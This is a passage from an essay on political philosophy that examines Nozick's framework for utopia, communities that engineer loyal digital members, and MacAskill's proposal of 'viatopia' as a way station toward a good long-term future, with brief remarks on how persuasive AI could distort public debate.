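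The article's most concrete suggestion is the Internet Government, a Society Library project that would represent perspectives instead of people. Citizens would submit arguments, the system would separate sound ones from fallacies, and laws would have to address all legitimate concerns instead of just winning a majority. The project is still an early concept, and whoever decided which concerns were legitimate would have great power. Ramsahoye also doesn't settle how to avoid both tolerating every culture and imposing the best one. Ramsahoye calls for an arrangement in which no community gains by expanding or closing itself off, but doesn't explain how to achieve it.

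### Members who never want to leave

Even a perfect guarantee of exit would not help people who cannot want to leave. Ramsahoye mentions that states might one day manufacture members whose values make them want to stay. Suppose a colony of 100 people creates 1,000 digital minds that want above all to serve it. When an inspector privately offers each one a home elsewhere and the money to get there, they all sincerely refuse.

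By Nozick's test, the colony is the servants' utopia, because there is nowhere they would rather live. Nozick bans made-to-order inhabitants, but only in imagined worlds. A watchman looking for large-scale suffering would find none. A rule against brainwashing would fix the problem that Bader found, but it would not cover these servants, because brainwashing overrides a person's earlier wishes and the servants never wanted anything else.

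The servants' decision to stay is no evidence that the colony treats them well, because their makers fixed their loyalty in advance and they would stay even if the colony doubled their work. This weakens the argument that the colony has wronged nobody, since the servants like their lives and would not exist if it had not wanted servants.

This suggests a further rule, that staying counts as consent only if sufficiently bad treatment would make the member want to leave. If 2 per cent of an ordinary town's people leave in a good year and 20 per cent in a bad one, its rulers have a reason to avoid bad years, but the colony's rulers have no such reason. A watchman could not mistreat people to test them, but it could examine how their makers had designed or trained them. It would have to check their responses to more than cruelty, because a maker could build servants who would flee a beating but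 never object to unpaid work.

The rule also has to allow ordinary upbringing. Hutterite parents may teach their children to love the colony and hope that they will stay, but some children leave anyway. The code could let communities make a wish to leave unlikely but forbid them to make it impossible. A drug that reliably removed the wish would break this rule, and so might an AI tutor that talked children out of every doubt. Without such a rule, the right to leave would protect people least in the communities that were best at shaping minds. But enforcing it would require someone to inspect how communities raise children and build minds, which goes far beyond what a minimal state does.

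### Viatopia as a way station

A permanent framework has to get such rules right for all time. In his January 2026 essay for Forethought, MacAskill proposes aiming first for *viatopia*, a stage at which society is well placed to reach a future close to the best possible, even if nobody can yet describe that future. He compares this to lost travellers climbing to higher ground before they know which way to go.

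A footnote defines a viatopia more exactly as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible future, meaning one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. If such a future is worth 100 and an empty one is worth 0, a society with a 60 per cent chance of the best future and a 40 per cent chance of an empty one scores 60, so it qualifies. If the 40 per cent were instead split equally between an empty future and one worth −100, the score would be 60 − 20 = 40, and the society would not qualify, even though its chance of the best future was the same.

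MacAskill's provisional list of what a viatopia needs includes material abundance, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe. He also wants it to keep many futures open, encourage people to reflect on their values, and organise debate so that better arguments win over time. Different moral views need room to flourish because people do not yet know what future they should aim for.

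Nozick wanted his framework to stay voluntary forever, whereas a viatopia is valuable mainly for what it leads to, and people could leave it if they eventually agreed on a better arrangement. MacAskill counts Nozick's framework as one possible viatopia. Ramsahoye puts viatopia first, as a stage that makes humanity safe, then the framework, and perhaps later a voluntary fusion of all cultures. One of MacAskill's readers suggested remaining in a viatopia forever, because a society that thinks it has found the final answer may be mistaken. A viatopia would then be much more like a permanent framework.

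Persuasive AI makes it harder to know when people have reflected enough. MacAskill expects that superintelligence could make the period of reflection quite short, but speeding up debate would not necessarily improve it. In the 2026 experiments with elite debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues found that participants mostly could not tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and that persuasion depended more on the number of claims than on their accuracy. A debate that worked this way would favour whoever had the most computing power.

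MacAskill's earlier version of the idea, a "morally exploratory world", relies on individual free choice to make the best societies win out over time. If communities could manufacture loyal members, the communities that made the most could win instead. A viatopia would use people's choices to help decide where humanity should go, so it needs a rule about engineered members even more than Nozick's framework does.
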